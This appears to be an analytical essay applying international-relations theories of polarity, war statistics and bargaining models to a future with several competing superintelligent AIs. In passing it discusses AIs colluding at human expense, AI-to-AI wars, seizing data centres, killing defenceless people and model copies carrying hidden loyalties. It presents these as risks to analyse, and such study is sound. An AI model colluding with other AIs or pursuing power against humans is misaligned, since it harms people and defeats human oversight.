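Deutsch and Singer expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers toward many. They gave two reasons, both based on the number of powers.

A system of n powers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two powers form only one pair, so every serious dispute sets the same two against each other, and each comes to regard the other as the enemy. Five powers form ten pairs, and a power that opposes its neighbour over a border may need that neighbour's help over trade or against a third power, so it cannot risk a permanent feud.

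This works only if different issues divide the powers along different lines, and a clever power can exploit these divisions. The political scientist Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, points out that a power threatened on one issue has a reason to inflame another issue that splits its opponents. His example is the Soviet Union, which overcame Arab distaste for communism by arming militant Arab governments against Israel.

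The second reason is that a government's attention is limited, because it has only so many diplomats and analysts and its leaders have only so many hours. If there are n powers and a government divides its attention equally among its rivals, each rival gets 1/(n − 1) of the total.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 10 | 45 | 11% |
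| 12 | 66 | 9% |

Deutsch and Singer then suppose that a conflict needs some minimum share of a power's attention before it can lead to fighting. If the minimum is 10 per cent, each of eleven equal powers can give each rival exactly that much, and with twelve or more powers no conflict gets enough attention to become dangerous. Divided attention should also slow arms races, because a power watching four rivals will respond less strongly when any one of them arms.

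Without the minimum, adding powers could raise the total risk of war. Suppose the risk within a pair were proportional to the attention that the two powers gave each other. Going from two powers to ten would cut the risk for each pair to a ninth, but there would be 45 pairs, so the total risk would be five times as high. If the risk were instead proportional to the square of attention, it would fall to 1/81 for each pair, and the total would be about 56 per cent of the two-power level. The case for many powers therefore depends on how steeply the risk falls as attention does, which Deutsch and Singer had to assume.

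Their point about arms races has a similar gap. Suppose one of two powers adds 10 units of arms, and each power answers any increase by the other with one nine-tenths as large. The responses shrink with each round, and the two end up with 100 extra units between them. Now suppose there are five powers, and each divides its response equally among its four rivals. Each power matches only 22.5 per cent of any one rival's increase, but four powers now respond to each increase. The five together still add 100 units, so the race is just as large overall, though weaker within each pair. Whether this is safer depends on whether a power can use weapons it bought against one rival to fight another. It can do that with a long-range missile or a data centre, but not with a fortress on the wrong border.

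Real powers don't divide their attention equally, either. If a power devotes 40 per cent of its attention to the rival it fears most, that share is far above the 10 per cent line, however many powers there are. Europe had five great powers between 1740 and 1815, so even an equal division would have given each rival 25 per cent, and Britain and France were preoccupied with each other for much of that time.

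Deutsch and Singer conceded that even multipolar systems are "self-destroying" in the long run, though they thought a system of two tight blocs was much less stable over any period. They cited the Italian city states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to ten between 1300 and 1527. Unless new powers arise, the number can only fall. If each of ten powers had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing in any year, and none were replaced, about six would be left on average after 50 years and fewer than four after a century. Deutsch and Singer hoped that a larger number of powers would give people time to find a more dependable basis for world order. They also set aside any radical change in weapons, which makes their argument harder to apply to AI.

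### The case for two

Waltz started from the same formula for pairs and drew the opposite conclusion. In *Theory of International Politics*, he lists nine reasons why smaller systems work better than larger ones. Several concern the work of bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. Each pair of powers has to do this work, so the total grows faster than the number of powers. Meanwhile, each power's share of the benefit shrinks, from about half in an agreement between two to a third in an agreement among three, which weakens its incentive to make the agreement work. A member of a small group also has a larger stake in preserving the system.

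Each power must also worry about deals between its rivals. With two powers, there are no such deals. With five, each power has four relationships of its own and must watch six more between its rivals, who may be plotting against it. With ten, it has nine of its own and 36 to watch.

Waltz's better-known argument is about mistakes. Among several powers, leaders may misjudge who threatens whom and who will deal with the threat, as the British and French did in the 1930s. Two powers have no such doubts. Each knows that the other is the danger and that nobody else will take care of it. They tend to overreact instead, treating a small gain by the other side anywhere in the world as a loss. Waltz accepted this and thought it the lesser evil, because overreaction wastes money on arms and at worst leads to limited wars, while miscalculation can let a danger grow until it takes a great war to stop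 it. (People in Korea and Vietnam might have ranked the two evils differently.)

He also thought that depending on allies was dangerous. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded and could count on only one great-power ally, Austria-Hungary. When that ally quarrelled with Serbia, Germany promised it unconditional support, the "blank cheque", and most of Europe was soon at war. The two superpowers of the Cold War were strong enough to do without any particular ally, so they could restrain the ones they had. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States made them withdraw. The Soviet Union later lost China as an ally and remained a superpower.

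Waltz argued that small groups of powers are steadier partly because their members can collude more easily, but collusion between AIs could come at human expense. His idea comes from industries with a few large firms, which learn each other's habits and avoid price wars, often without a formal agreement. Among nuclear-armed states, this sort of understanding was mostly welcome because it helped keep crises under control. In industry, however, it raises prices for customers, and people who hope that AIs will police each other could be harmed by it in the same way. They need each AI to expose the others' misconduct and refuse any private settlement that would harm humans. If Waltz is right, such a settlement would be easiest to reach with the same small number of AIs that is most likely to keep the peace.

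### Uncertainty, blocs and a single case

Both sides of this debate accept that a system with more powers is harder to predict. They disagree about how leaders respond to that uncertainty. Bueno de Mesquita (1978), in *Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War*, noticed that writers on polarity had generally assumed, often implicitly, either that leaders take risks under uncertainty or that they avoid them. If leaders are cautious, many powers are safer, because a leader who doesn't know who will join the other side won't attack, whereas one who takes risks may attack anyway. Bueno de Mesquita also considered the possibility that uncertainty comes from changes in the system and has little to do with the number of powers. If so, a stable system of six powers might be easier to predict than a system of two that is about to gain a third.

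There is some evidence that uncertainty makes leaders cautious. *When Does War Transpire?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2017) summarises a study that measured how hard it was to tell which states in a region might join a war. Going from low to high uncertainty cut the expected number of conflicts per year to about a quarter, other things being equal. This counts against Waltz, but the leaders were human, and an AI's attitude to risk would depend on its training. If several developers used similar methods, their AIs might all turn out cautious or all reckless. Adding more AIs would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

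Wayman reconciled part of Waltz's view with part of Deutsch and Singer's by separating the distribution of power from the pattern of alliances. A system is power bipolar if two hostile powers are so far ahead that they can defend themselves without allies. It is cluster bipolar if nearly all states belong to one of two hostile blocs. A system can be one without being the other. In the Second World War, several powers that needed each other's help fought in two blocs. By the early 1970s, two superpowers still dominated Europe, but their blocs had loosened.

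Waltz's argument about self-reliance is about how strong states are, while Deutsch and Singer's argument about shifting partners is about which states side with each other. Wayman therefore expected wars to stay small when two powers were dominant, but to become more frequent when states formed two rigid blocs, because no neutrals would be left to mediate. The twentieth-century data fitted both expectations, while the nineteenth-century data fitted only the first. On this account, the safest arrangement would be two dominant powers and many states that belong to neither camp. Wayman acknowledged that a clash between the two powers could still escalate into nuclear war.

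Another weakness of Waltz's case is that it depends heavily on the Cold War. The political scientist Dale Copeland objected in 1996 that this was a single example, and that nuclear weapons could explain the same peace. A state that can destroy its attacker even after absorbing a first strike is dangerous to attack however many other powers there are. Copeland found that earlier pairs of rival powers, including Athens and Sparta, and Rome and Carthage, had ended up in major wars. He argued that a declining power may be readier to attack when it has only one rival, since it need not fear that others will join in or profit while the two exhaust each other.

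But Copeland's examples depend on how one counts the powers. Wayman treats the war between Athens and Sparta as typical of a system with several powers, because each side relied on its coalition. Athens could not let Corinth take over the navy of its friend Corcyra, and Sparta could not let Corinth be defeated. With so few cases, reclassifying one makes a real difference to the comparison. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing*, a 2023 review for American policymakers, found little evidence that a multipolar world would be worse for the United States than the alternatives.

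### Three powers

Theorists disagree most sharply about systems of three powers. Waltz thought that two of the three could easily gang up on the third and divide the spoils, leaving only two powers. Wagner found that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number.

Wagner's result is easiest to understand with three equal powers, A, B and C. If A is about to conquer B, C has to rescue B, or it will soon face an opponent twice its size with nobody left to help. A knows this, so it has little to gain by attacking. A joint attack has a related problem. Suppose each power has 100 units of strength, and A and B agree to divide C's equally. If A grabs 51 units instead of 50, it will have more than half of the total and can finish off B. Nothing enforces promises under anarchy, so B has good reason to switch sides and save C before the division is complete.

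So C's safety depends partly on A and B being unable to trust each other. Wagner likewise says that victims keep their independence partly because allies cannot stop one another from taking advantage when they share out the spoils. He suggests the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example. He also found that a greater ability to make binding agreements may make a system less stable. This could make a world of AIs less stable, because they might be able to inspect each other's code or commit themselves in other ways that states can't. If A and B could guarantee an equal split, each would end up with 150 units and B would lose its reason to spare C.

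Ordeshook and colleagues thought three powers were more stable than two, because if one of two powers starts to weaken, there is no third to restore the balance and the weakening power is unlikely to last long. If one of two superintelligent systems failed in this way, the survivor would be a singleton.

The powers in most trios are not equally strong, and the differences affect who allies with whom. Dylan Motin's *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* uses an example from the political scientist Randall Schweller in which A has 9 points of strength, B has 6 and C has 3. The winners of a war divide the loser's points, and the stronger winner takes more.

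| Allies | Loser | Strengths afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | A 11, B 7 |
| A and C | B | A 13, C 5 |
| B and C | A | B 12, C 6 |

B does best by joining C against A. C also does best by joining B, which gives it its highest total and the smallest remaining opponent relative to its own size. This would explain the alliances against the strongest power that Motin found in his historical cases. But even C's best result leaves it alone with a power twice as strong. C would be safer if it helped B hold A back and then stopped, so that all three survived. B might not want to stop, since it could double its strength by destroying A, but B and C together are only as strong as A, so they are better placed to deter it than to destroy it.

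Wagner found that unequal distributions of power can be more stable than equal ones. This fits the earlier example, where one power held exactly half and neither of the others would help it gain more. Motin, by contrast, argues that three-power systems are the most violent, because any friendliness between two powers threatens the third with destruction, and it has no fourth power to turn to. Relations are as tense as in a two-power system, but a war can start between any of three pairs.

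His Mediterranean case partly supports each of them. Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, which stretched from Syria into Iran, shared the eastern Mediterranean from 281 to 202 BC. They were far from equal. Egypt took in about 14,800 talents of silver a year and Macedon about 200, though Macedon could field some 40,000 troops to Egypt's 70,000 or more. All three survived for nearly eighty years, but Egypt and the Seleucids fought repeatedly over Syria. The case therefore roughly fits Wagner's view if stability means survival, and Motin's if it means peace.

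### A handful of AIs or a large population

If three to five developers each ended up with one superintelligent system, Deutsch and Singer's argument would give little reason to expect stability. Each AI would give each of its rivals between a quarter and a half of its attention, well above 10 per cent. Waltz's argument fits a group of this size better, since so few AIs could watch each other closely and strike bargains. But the clarity he admired exists only when there are exactly two powers. In a group of four, each AI would still have to guess who would side with whom, and could still hope that another would deal with the strongest. The AIs might well collude as easily as Waltz expected of small groups, yet remain unsure who threatens whom. With three AIs, two might also combine against the third, and this danger would be greater if they could bind themselves to a fair division.

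Deutsch and Singer's argument applies well to a large population. A thousand equal AIs would form 499,500 pairs, and each AI could give each rival only about 0.1 per cent of its attention. A deal among enough of them to dominate the rest would be hard to arrange and harder to keep secret. But a thousand AIs could amount to far fewer powers. If they all ran on three models, and AIs with the same model took each other's side, there would be three blocs, which is much closer to Wayman's clustered system than to the one Deutsch and Singer had in mind. Counting a thousand powers would also be an overstatement if three AIs held 90 per cent of the computing power and the other 997 shared the rest.

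The limit on attention may not hold either, because an AI that can copy itself could assign a copy to every rival. This would remove the restraint on arms races that Deutsch and Singer described. It would also weaken Waltz's objection to large systems, since an AI with enough copies could easily follow all 45 relationships in a ten-power world, though it might still not know what the others had agreed in private. Where AIs serve governments, however, ministers could still worry about only a few threats in a week, no matter how many reports their AIs write, and they might pick the wrong ones.

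The speed of competition would affect a large population too. Deutsch and Singer valued additional powers because they buy time. If each power had a 1 per cent chance of being lost each year, ten powers would take about a century to fall below four. If AIs competed so fast that the same chance applied each week, and nobody built replacements, the fall would take less than two years.

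## What the record of great-power wars shows

Deutsch and Singer had to assume how steeply the risk of war falls as powers divide their attention, and Waltz had to assume that miscalculation is worse than overreaction. A long enough record of wars could in principle show who was right. Political scientists have listed the wars of the last five centuries and compared them with the number of powers at the time, their relative strength and their alliances.

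### Two lists of wars

Most of this research depends on two lists that the political scientist Jack Levy compiled in *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983, reissued 2014), one of the great powers since 1495 and one of the wars they fought. The list of wars, which Goldstein reprints in *Data Analysis 3*, runs to 1975 and contains 119 wars, 64 of which had great powers on both sides. The published data for the first three centuries, Levy's *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815* (1994), include a war only if it killed an average of at least 1,000 people in battle each year. Deciding which states count as great powers takes some judgement, because a great power has to be militarily strong, able to act beyond its borders, and regarded as a great power by other powers.

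Grouping the 64 wars by the century in which they began shows that they became rarer and much bloodier.

| Period | Wars between great powers | Great-power soldiers killed | Average per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 0.9 million | 33,000 |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 3.8 million | 225,000 |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 3.5 million | 350,000 |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 2.3 million | 460,000 |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 21.7 million | 4.3 million |

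The exact numbers depend on how one divides the fighting into wars. Levy counted the Thirty Years' War as four wars, and counting it as one would reduce the seventeenth-century total to 14. But no plausible regrouping would remove the trend. Goldstein found only three years without a great-power war between 1511 and 1606, even leaving out the wars against Turkey.

The second list comes from the Correlates of War project, long led by J. David Singer, Deutsch's co-author, and covers wars since 1816. The project's *Inter StateWars Codebook* (2023) defines a war as a conflict that kills at least 1,000 combatants in battle within twelve months. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or loses 100. Both sides must also be capable of "effective resistance", a requirement meant to separate wars from massacres. If a superintelligent system killed a great many people who had no means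 of fighting back, these rules would not count it as a war.

Both lists have critics. To count as a state before 1920, a country needed formal diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, a rule that leaves out much of Africa and Asia. Fazal, in *State Membership in the International System*, added countries that had only signed treaties with one of the two. *A deeper look at interstate war data* presents a rival list that corrects what it calls a "high number of coding errors" in the Correlates of War data. Mansfield (1988), in *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, found that several lists correlated poorly with one another. Even so, many of his tests on trade, economic cycles and dominant powers gave much the same results whichever list he used.

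### Strength and alliances

In 1972, Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey published one of the first large tests of whether an even distribution of power prevents war. They combined population, industry and military forces into an index of each major power's capabilities, and compared how unequal the powers were with the amount of war in the years that followed. A more even distribution was associated with less war in the nineteenth century, which supports the theory that a balance of power prevents war, but with more war in the twentieth, which supports the rival theory that a concentration of power does.

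Wayman used an updated version of their data to test his distinction between how strength is distributed and how alliances cluster. He measured both about every five years from 1815 to 1965 and compared each measurement with the wars that major powers fought over the next five years. His main measure of war was the nation-month, one month of war for one country, so a year-long war between two countries counts as 24 nation-months.

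To measure strength, he calculated the two strongest powers' share of the major powers' total capabilities, and called the system "power bipolar" if that share was over half. This standard is loose enough to include five powers with 30, 21, 17, 17 and 15 per cent of the total, which Waltz would certainly have called a multipolar system. By this standard, the system was bipolar for about two-thirds of the period, whereas Waltz thought it became bipolar only after 1945.

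For alliances, he defined a bloc as a group of powers that all had defence pacts with each other. He then added the number of blocs to the number of powers outside any bloc and divided by the total number of powers, so lower values mean tighter blocs. If three of five powers form a bloc and the other two stay out, the result is 3/5, or 0.6.

The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 over the whole period, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. So if AIs were like major powers in this respect, we could infer almost nothing about who was allied with whom from how computing power was divided among them.

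The system was power multipolar in 34 per cent of the years, and 27 per cent of the major powers' wars began in those years. Wars therefore began about 28 per cent less often in multipolar years than in bipolar ones, though Wayman found that the difference could easily be due to chance. The wars differed more in size than in frequency. Three-quarters of those in multipolar years were large, while three-quarters of those in bipolar years were small. These results favour Waltz on the size of wars and, very slightly, Deutsch and Singer on their frequency.

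But these percentages describe very few events. Singer and his colleague Melvin Small had listed thirty major-power wars for the period. If Wayman counted about as many, about eight broke out in multipolar years and about six of those were large, including the two world wars. If the Second World War grew out of the First, there are even fewer independent cases.

The relationship between alliances and war reversed between the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In the twentieth century, a loosening of blocs over five years tended to precede less war in the next five (a correlation of −0.48), and a tightening tended to precede more. In the nineteenth century, loosening tended to precede more war (0.31). Wayman suggested that nineteenth-century governments that expected war left their blocs to keep their options open, but he had no data on hostility to test this. Tight blocs may not have caused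 the twentieth-century wars either, because governments that expect a war have good reason to tighten their alliances first. No correlation in the study accounted for as much as half of the variation in war.

In 1975, Bueno de Mesquita had reached the opposite conclusion about the twentieth century. He counted the groups that alliances divided all states into, then calculated the number of possible pairs of groups, which he called interaction opportunities. He found that more pairs were correlated with more war in the next five years (0.32), and that a recent increase in pairs was a better predictor (0.52). Deutsch and Singer had expected more pairs to bring peace.

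Wayman attributed the conflicting results to what each study counted. His own covered only the major powers, while Bueno de Mesquita's covered every state. For 1960, Bueno de Mesquita's method put Finland and Mongolia in a group of their own. Adding that group to the ten others raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. The two methods even give conflicting pictures of the 1950s, which had unusually tight blocs by one measure and unusually many groups by the other. Wayman's objection seems right for a study of wars between major powers.

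Michael Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, studied systems of states in Asia and pre-unification Hawaii as well as the major powers of Europe. He found that systems with more powers and more members tended to have more wars, and concluded that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". This is nearly the reverse of Wayman's finding. Wayman suspected that Haas had classified systems by impression and had mixed up strength with alliances. Haas acknowledged that there were too few specialists on Asia and Hawaii to check his classifications of those systems.

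### One central war every 19 years

In Motin's 2024 study, central wars broke out more often in three-power systems (one every 19 years) than in multipolar systems (one every 39 years) or bipolar ones (one every 35). The three-power figure comes from three historical cases with nine central wars over a total of 174 years. The multipolar figure comes from Levy's count of ten such wars in Europe between 1556 and 1945, and the bipolar figure from six cases covering 1,015 years.

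On these figures, central wars broke out at about twice the rate in three-power systems as in the others. But the three-power systems had only nine wars and the others ten, so chance could explain much of the difference. If wars broke out independently and at the same underlying rate in both kinds of system, there would still be about a one in ten chance of nine or more of the nineteen falling in three-power systems.

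The figures also depend on how one counts wars. China's Three Kingdoms fought almost without a break from 214 to 264 AD, and Motin acknowledges that one could treat the whole period as a single conflict, but he counts three central wars. He leaves out a war of 267 to 261 BC between Egypt and Macedon because it threatened neither power's survival. When he uses a larger set of historical cases, multipolar systems have one war every 85 years instead of every 39, while bipolar systems have one every 31 years instead of every 35. Two powers and many powers look about equally dangerous in the smaller set, but many powers look much safer in the larger one, as Deutsch and Singer expected.

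The comparison also sets ancient Syria and China against early modern Europe, which differed from them in much more than the number of powers. All three of Motin's cases involved rulers who wanted to rebuild a lost empire, either Alexander's or a unified China. Rulers with that aim might have fought just as often in a system of five powers.

### Whether great-power war has declined

A decline in war since 1945 would be good news for anyone who hopes that powerful rivals can learn to live together. The best-known case for one is *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, by the psychologist Steven Pinker, which reports declines in every form of violence it examines. According to the *Hemoclysm Working Paper*, Pinker's case about war concentrates on the decades after 1945 and those after the Cold War. The same paper cites Azar Gat, who dates the decline much earlier and points out that the nineteenth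 century already had two long peaces between great powers. On Levy's list they would be the gaps from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. (The second did not end well.)

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought the recent decline in war could be chance. Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* reports his argument that one would have to wait 150 years after the last major war, until about 2095, to be sure it wasn't.

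Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested the idea on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using the Correlates of War data. He started from a model proposed by Richardson, in which a new war is equally likely to begin in any year and its size is a random draw from a power law. Under a power law, very large events are rare but much more common than most people would guess. By Clauset's estimate, wars above any given size are about three times as common as wars above ten times that size. Under this model, a long run of small wars could occur even if large wars had not become any less likely.

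Clauset defined a large war as one with more than 26,625 battle deaths, which is the top quarter of his list. Ten began between 1914 and 1939, about one every 2.7 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, about one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories, keeping the dates of the 95 wars on his list but drawing each war's size at random from the sizes on the list. In 62 per cent of these histories, at least one stretch of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars. A peace like the one after 1945 is therefore quite ordinary even if the underlying risk of large wars has not changed. Clauset estimated that the pattern would have to last about another hundred years to be statistically convincing evidence of a change, which roughly agrees with Braumoeller.

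Clauset says his test rules out only a dramatic change, because large wars are so few that it could have missed a moderate one. He also cites evidence that alliances, trade and democracy have made war less likely in some places. Conflicts in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset a real decline in war among European powers.

Part of the dispute is about what to divide by. Pinker divides deaths by population, which makes sense for estimating one person's risk of dying in a war. But world population has grown so fast that almost any steady number of deaths looks like a decline when measured this way. Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states has the same effect. If 50 states became 200, the pairs would increase from 1,225 to 19,900, and a constant number of wars would look like a 94 per cent fall. Where a single war could kill everyone, the relevant measure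 is the total number of wars, because a world of a thousand AIs could have a central war every decade and still look peaceful when wars are divided by pairs.

Clauset's test also covers wars between all states, but the claim about AI concerns wars between great powers, for which the evidence of decline is stronger. Nine great-power wars began between the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 and the end of the Korean War in 1953, or about one every 15 years. None has begun in the 73 years since. If wars had continued to begin independently at the old rate, the chance of a gap this long would be under 1 per cent. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a decline, because the count starts just after a war ended and several of the nine wars were connected. Even so, great powers are very likely less ready to fight each other now than they were in 1860.

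The evidence about central wars is much weaker. At Motin's rate of one every 39 years, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 is about 12 per cent, which is low but not astonishing. Goldstein suggested that great-power wars after 1945 may be even rarer and even worse than before, and the record so far is consistent with that. Fewer wars would be little comfort if the next one involved thousands of nuclear weapons or something more dangerous.

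### One nuclear era and several ways of counting

Even a definite decline would not show that having two powers caused it. Copeland's point about nuclear weapons applies here too. Statistics can separate two possible causes only if each sometimes occurs without the other, and no modern two-power system has existed without nuclear weapons. Great powers have also not fought each other since the Cold War, a period that some describe as having one superpower and others as having several powers.

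Scholars disagree throughout the literature about how to count powers. A University of Alabama thesis, *A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), attributes the inconsistent results to the lack of a common definition of polarity. Haas treated mid-eighteenth-century Hawaii as a three-power system, but Motin counts four powers there. Some scholars treat the second half of the Cold War as a three-power system that included China. Motin does not, because China could not yet be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack. Counting those roughly two decades as a three-power system would add a long period without a central war to his most violent category.

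### Wars per year or wars per crisis

Nearly all these studies measure war per year or over periods of several years. Mansfield explains that the usual constant-rate model assumes that wars are independent and that the chance of war in a period does not depend on when the period begins. Even if both assumptions held for states, the rate might not carry over to AIs, because a year has no special role in causing wars. It is a convenient unit for governments that draw up annual budgets and take weeks to answer an ultimatum.

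If wars come mostly from crises that escalate, the chance of war in each crisis may be a better guide. If powers that fought a central war every 39 years had one serious crisis a year, each crisis would have about a 2.6 per cent chance of leading to a central war. AIs that had a serious crisis every week, and handled it no better, would have a central war about every nine months. To match the great powers' record, they would have to make each crisis 52 times less likely to lead to war.

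Superintelligent systems might manage that, or might avoid most crises by settling disputes early. But speed could also make each crisis more dangerous. In 1914, diplomats had 37 days between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Britain's declaration of war, and they still failed to settle the crisis. AIs might exchange as many threats and offers in an hour, before any human mediator had heard of the dispute. Where AIs serve governments, ministers might insist on approving each step, but they would face pressure to drop that requirement if a rival government already had.

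James's *Structure and Conflict in World Politics* tests theories of polarity on the international crises of 1929 to 1979. But human leaders managed all of those crises, and they were tired, afraid of dying and usually had at least a night to think. The rate of war per crisis might therefore be as misleading for AIs as the rate per year.

If powers fight mainly when one gains on another, a rate per change in relative strength may be more useful than either of these rates. New data centres and power stations take months or years to build, so changes in relative strength might come more slowly than crises, though software improvements could speed them up. If the ranking of the leading AIs changed every month, it would change 120 times in a decade, probably more than the ranking of Europe's great powers did in five centuries.

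## Shifts in relative strength as a cause of war

It isn't obvious why a change in relative strength should lead to war. A declining power could give a rising one a larger share of whatever they are competing for, and both would avoid the damage of fighting. Two premises of the argument for a balance among AIs depend on whether such peaceful adjustments work: premise 4, that no AI can grow too fast for the others, and premise 5, that rivalry will not turn into ruinous war.

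### Why any war needs explaining

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war wastes resources. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The range exists even when one side is much stronger. If A would win with probability 0.9, both sides would still prefer any split that gave A between 0.8 and 1.

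One obstacle to a deal is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A will insist on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6, which together exceed what there is to divide. Fearon pointed out that two fully rational rivals with the same information should not disagree like this, so one of them must know something that it cannot or will not reveal. Before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan could not change their minds by saying how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. This problem could be more severe for AIs, because an AI whose advantage is an undiscovered flaw in its rival's software cannot prove it has that advantage without helping the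 rival repair the flaw.

Private information can make a risk of war worth taking. Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and a cost of fighting of 0.1, so war is worth 0.5 to it on average. A doesn't know B's cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3. If A demands 0.6 of what is at stake, B will certainly accept. If A demands 0.7, B will fight whenever its cost is below 0.1, which is one time in three. The larger demand is still better for A on average, since two-thirds of 0.7 plus one-third of 0.5 is about 0.63. B could say beforehand that its cost was low, but it would say this even if it were false. Fearon proved that in this kind of game, such claims change neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random.

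But better information does not always bring peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) noted that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler, because it had learned that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Powell also doubted that ignorance could explain long wars, in which both sides have had years to assess each other. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

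A dispute may also be over something the rivals cannot divide. Fearon thought this rare, because they can usually add money or a concession on some other issue. Bostrom worried that a machine might gamble where people would not, which raises a similar problem, since an AI that cared only about controlling everything would see no value in controlling half. Powell replied that rivals who cannot divide something could still toss a coin, weighted to match their chances in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser of the toss might fight anyway, so the real obstacle to a settlement is that nobody can make the loser keep its word.

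Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ended in war and another didn't is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Disputes among three powers

Fearon's result is about two powers. *More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) found that three powers can go to war even if they know everything about each other and can make binding agreements. The dispute has to be over a policy that affects all three, such as how much of the world's energy to reserve for people.

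Suppose A wants the share to be 0, B wants 0.5 and C wants 1, and all three are equally strong. The winner of any war sets the policy, and fighting costs A 0.125 and C 0.1. If A fights B alone, the average result is 0.25, so A will reject any peaceful policy above 0.375. If C fights A alone, the average result is 0.5, so C will reject any below 0.4. No policy satisfies both. This couldn't happen with only two powers, because each would compare the offer with the same war.

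C can prevent war here by threatening to join a war between A and B. The average result of a three-way war is 0.5, so A would accept anything up to 0.625, and all three would accept a policy between 0.4 and 0.625. But the threat does not always work. Gallop gives a case in which B is three times as strong as each of the others and wants nearly the same policy as A. C would join the war, and A would still prefer war to any policy that C could accept.

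Such cases were uncommon in Gallop's simulations, where about 1.1 per cent of nearly seven million combinations of strengths, costs and preferences led to war. That figure depends on which combinations are tried and is not a forecast. Gallop also reports that real military disputes became wars about 15 per cent of the time when they involved more than two states, compared with 2 per cent when they involved only two. Some of that gap may be because serious disputes attract more participants.

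When three powers compete for a prize that can be divided, and each keeps its own share, they always have some way to split it that all three prefer to war, so the result does not apply. The problem would therefore remain for AIs with strong and differing views about how the whole world should be run, though AIs that only wanted computing power for their own use could avoid it.

Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, are more pessimistic. They model three rulers who share power in a dictatorship and find that most three-way arrangements break down even if nobody's relative strength is changing. The model resembles the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death, when Stalin allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. But in the model the winner takes the whole prize undamaged and the players cannot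 buy each other off, so it leaves out both the waste of fighting, which makes peace attractive, and the payments that could secure peace. The model would fit AIs best if they could seize each other's data centres intact.

### Promises that a rising power will break

Even two powers that agree about their chances of winning may fight if those chances are about to change. Suppose A and B dispute a stake that yields 1 in every period, and both value a benefit one period away at 0.9 of the same benefit today (a discount factor of 0.9). The whole stream is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The winner of a war keeps the stream, and war reduces each side's payoff by 1. B would win with probability 0.5 today but only 0.2 from the next period onwards.

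Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to B. Fighting in the next period would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so A would then need to offer B no more than that. Today A can offer B at most the whole stake for this period, which makes waiting worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to B. Since this is less than 4, B attacks now.

Both would have preferred a lasting deal. If A gave B 0.45 of the stake in every period, B would have 4.5 instead of 4, and A would have 5.5 instead of the 4 it can expect from war. But both know today that once B has weakened, A can cut B's share to 0.1 and B will still have no reason to fight. Fearon stressed that B fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack by A.

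Whether B attacks depends on how far its chance of winning is going to fall.

| B's chance next period | Most that waiting is worth | Value of fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.90 | 4 | War |
| 0.40 | 3.70 | 4 | War |
| 0.433 | 4.00 | 4 | Tipping point |
| 0.45 | 4.15 | 4 | Peace |

War starts when the decline in one period exceeds about 6.7 percentage points. A 10-point decline in one period would start a war, but a 30-point decline could pass peacefully if it were slow enough.

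Making war more damaging to B raises the tipping point only slightly, until the damage is large enough to rule out an attack. If war does B damage worth 2 instead of 1, the tipping point rises only to 7.8 points, because the extra damage also makes fighting later less attractive, which weakens B's bargaining position in the next period. But if the damage exceeds 4, fighting now is worth less than 1 to B, and A can always offer more than that by giving B the whole stake for one period. B would then not attack, however large the shift. This may be why the United States did not fight the Soviet Union to stop it catching up once both had large nuclear arsenals. An AI that threatened to make those arsenals useless would remove this protection as well as shift the balance of power.

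Powell showed that the same mechanism underlies several causes of war that seem different, including the advantage of striking first. In each, peace breaks down when strength shifts by more in one period than the rivals save by not fighting.

A rising power can sometimes solve the problem by giving away part of its new strength. In the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, and Fearon interprets the practice as a solution of this kind. AIs may find this easier than kings did, since a developer could send its rival a copy of an improved model within hours, but the rival would have to be sure the copy contained no hidden loyalty to its maker.

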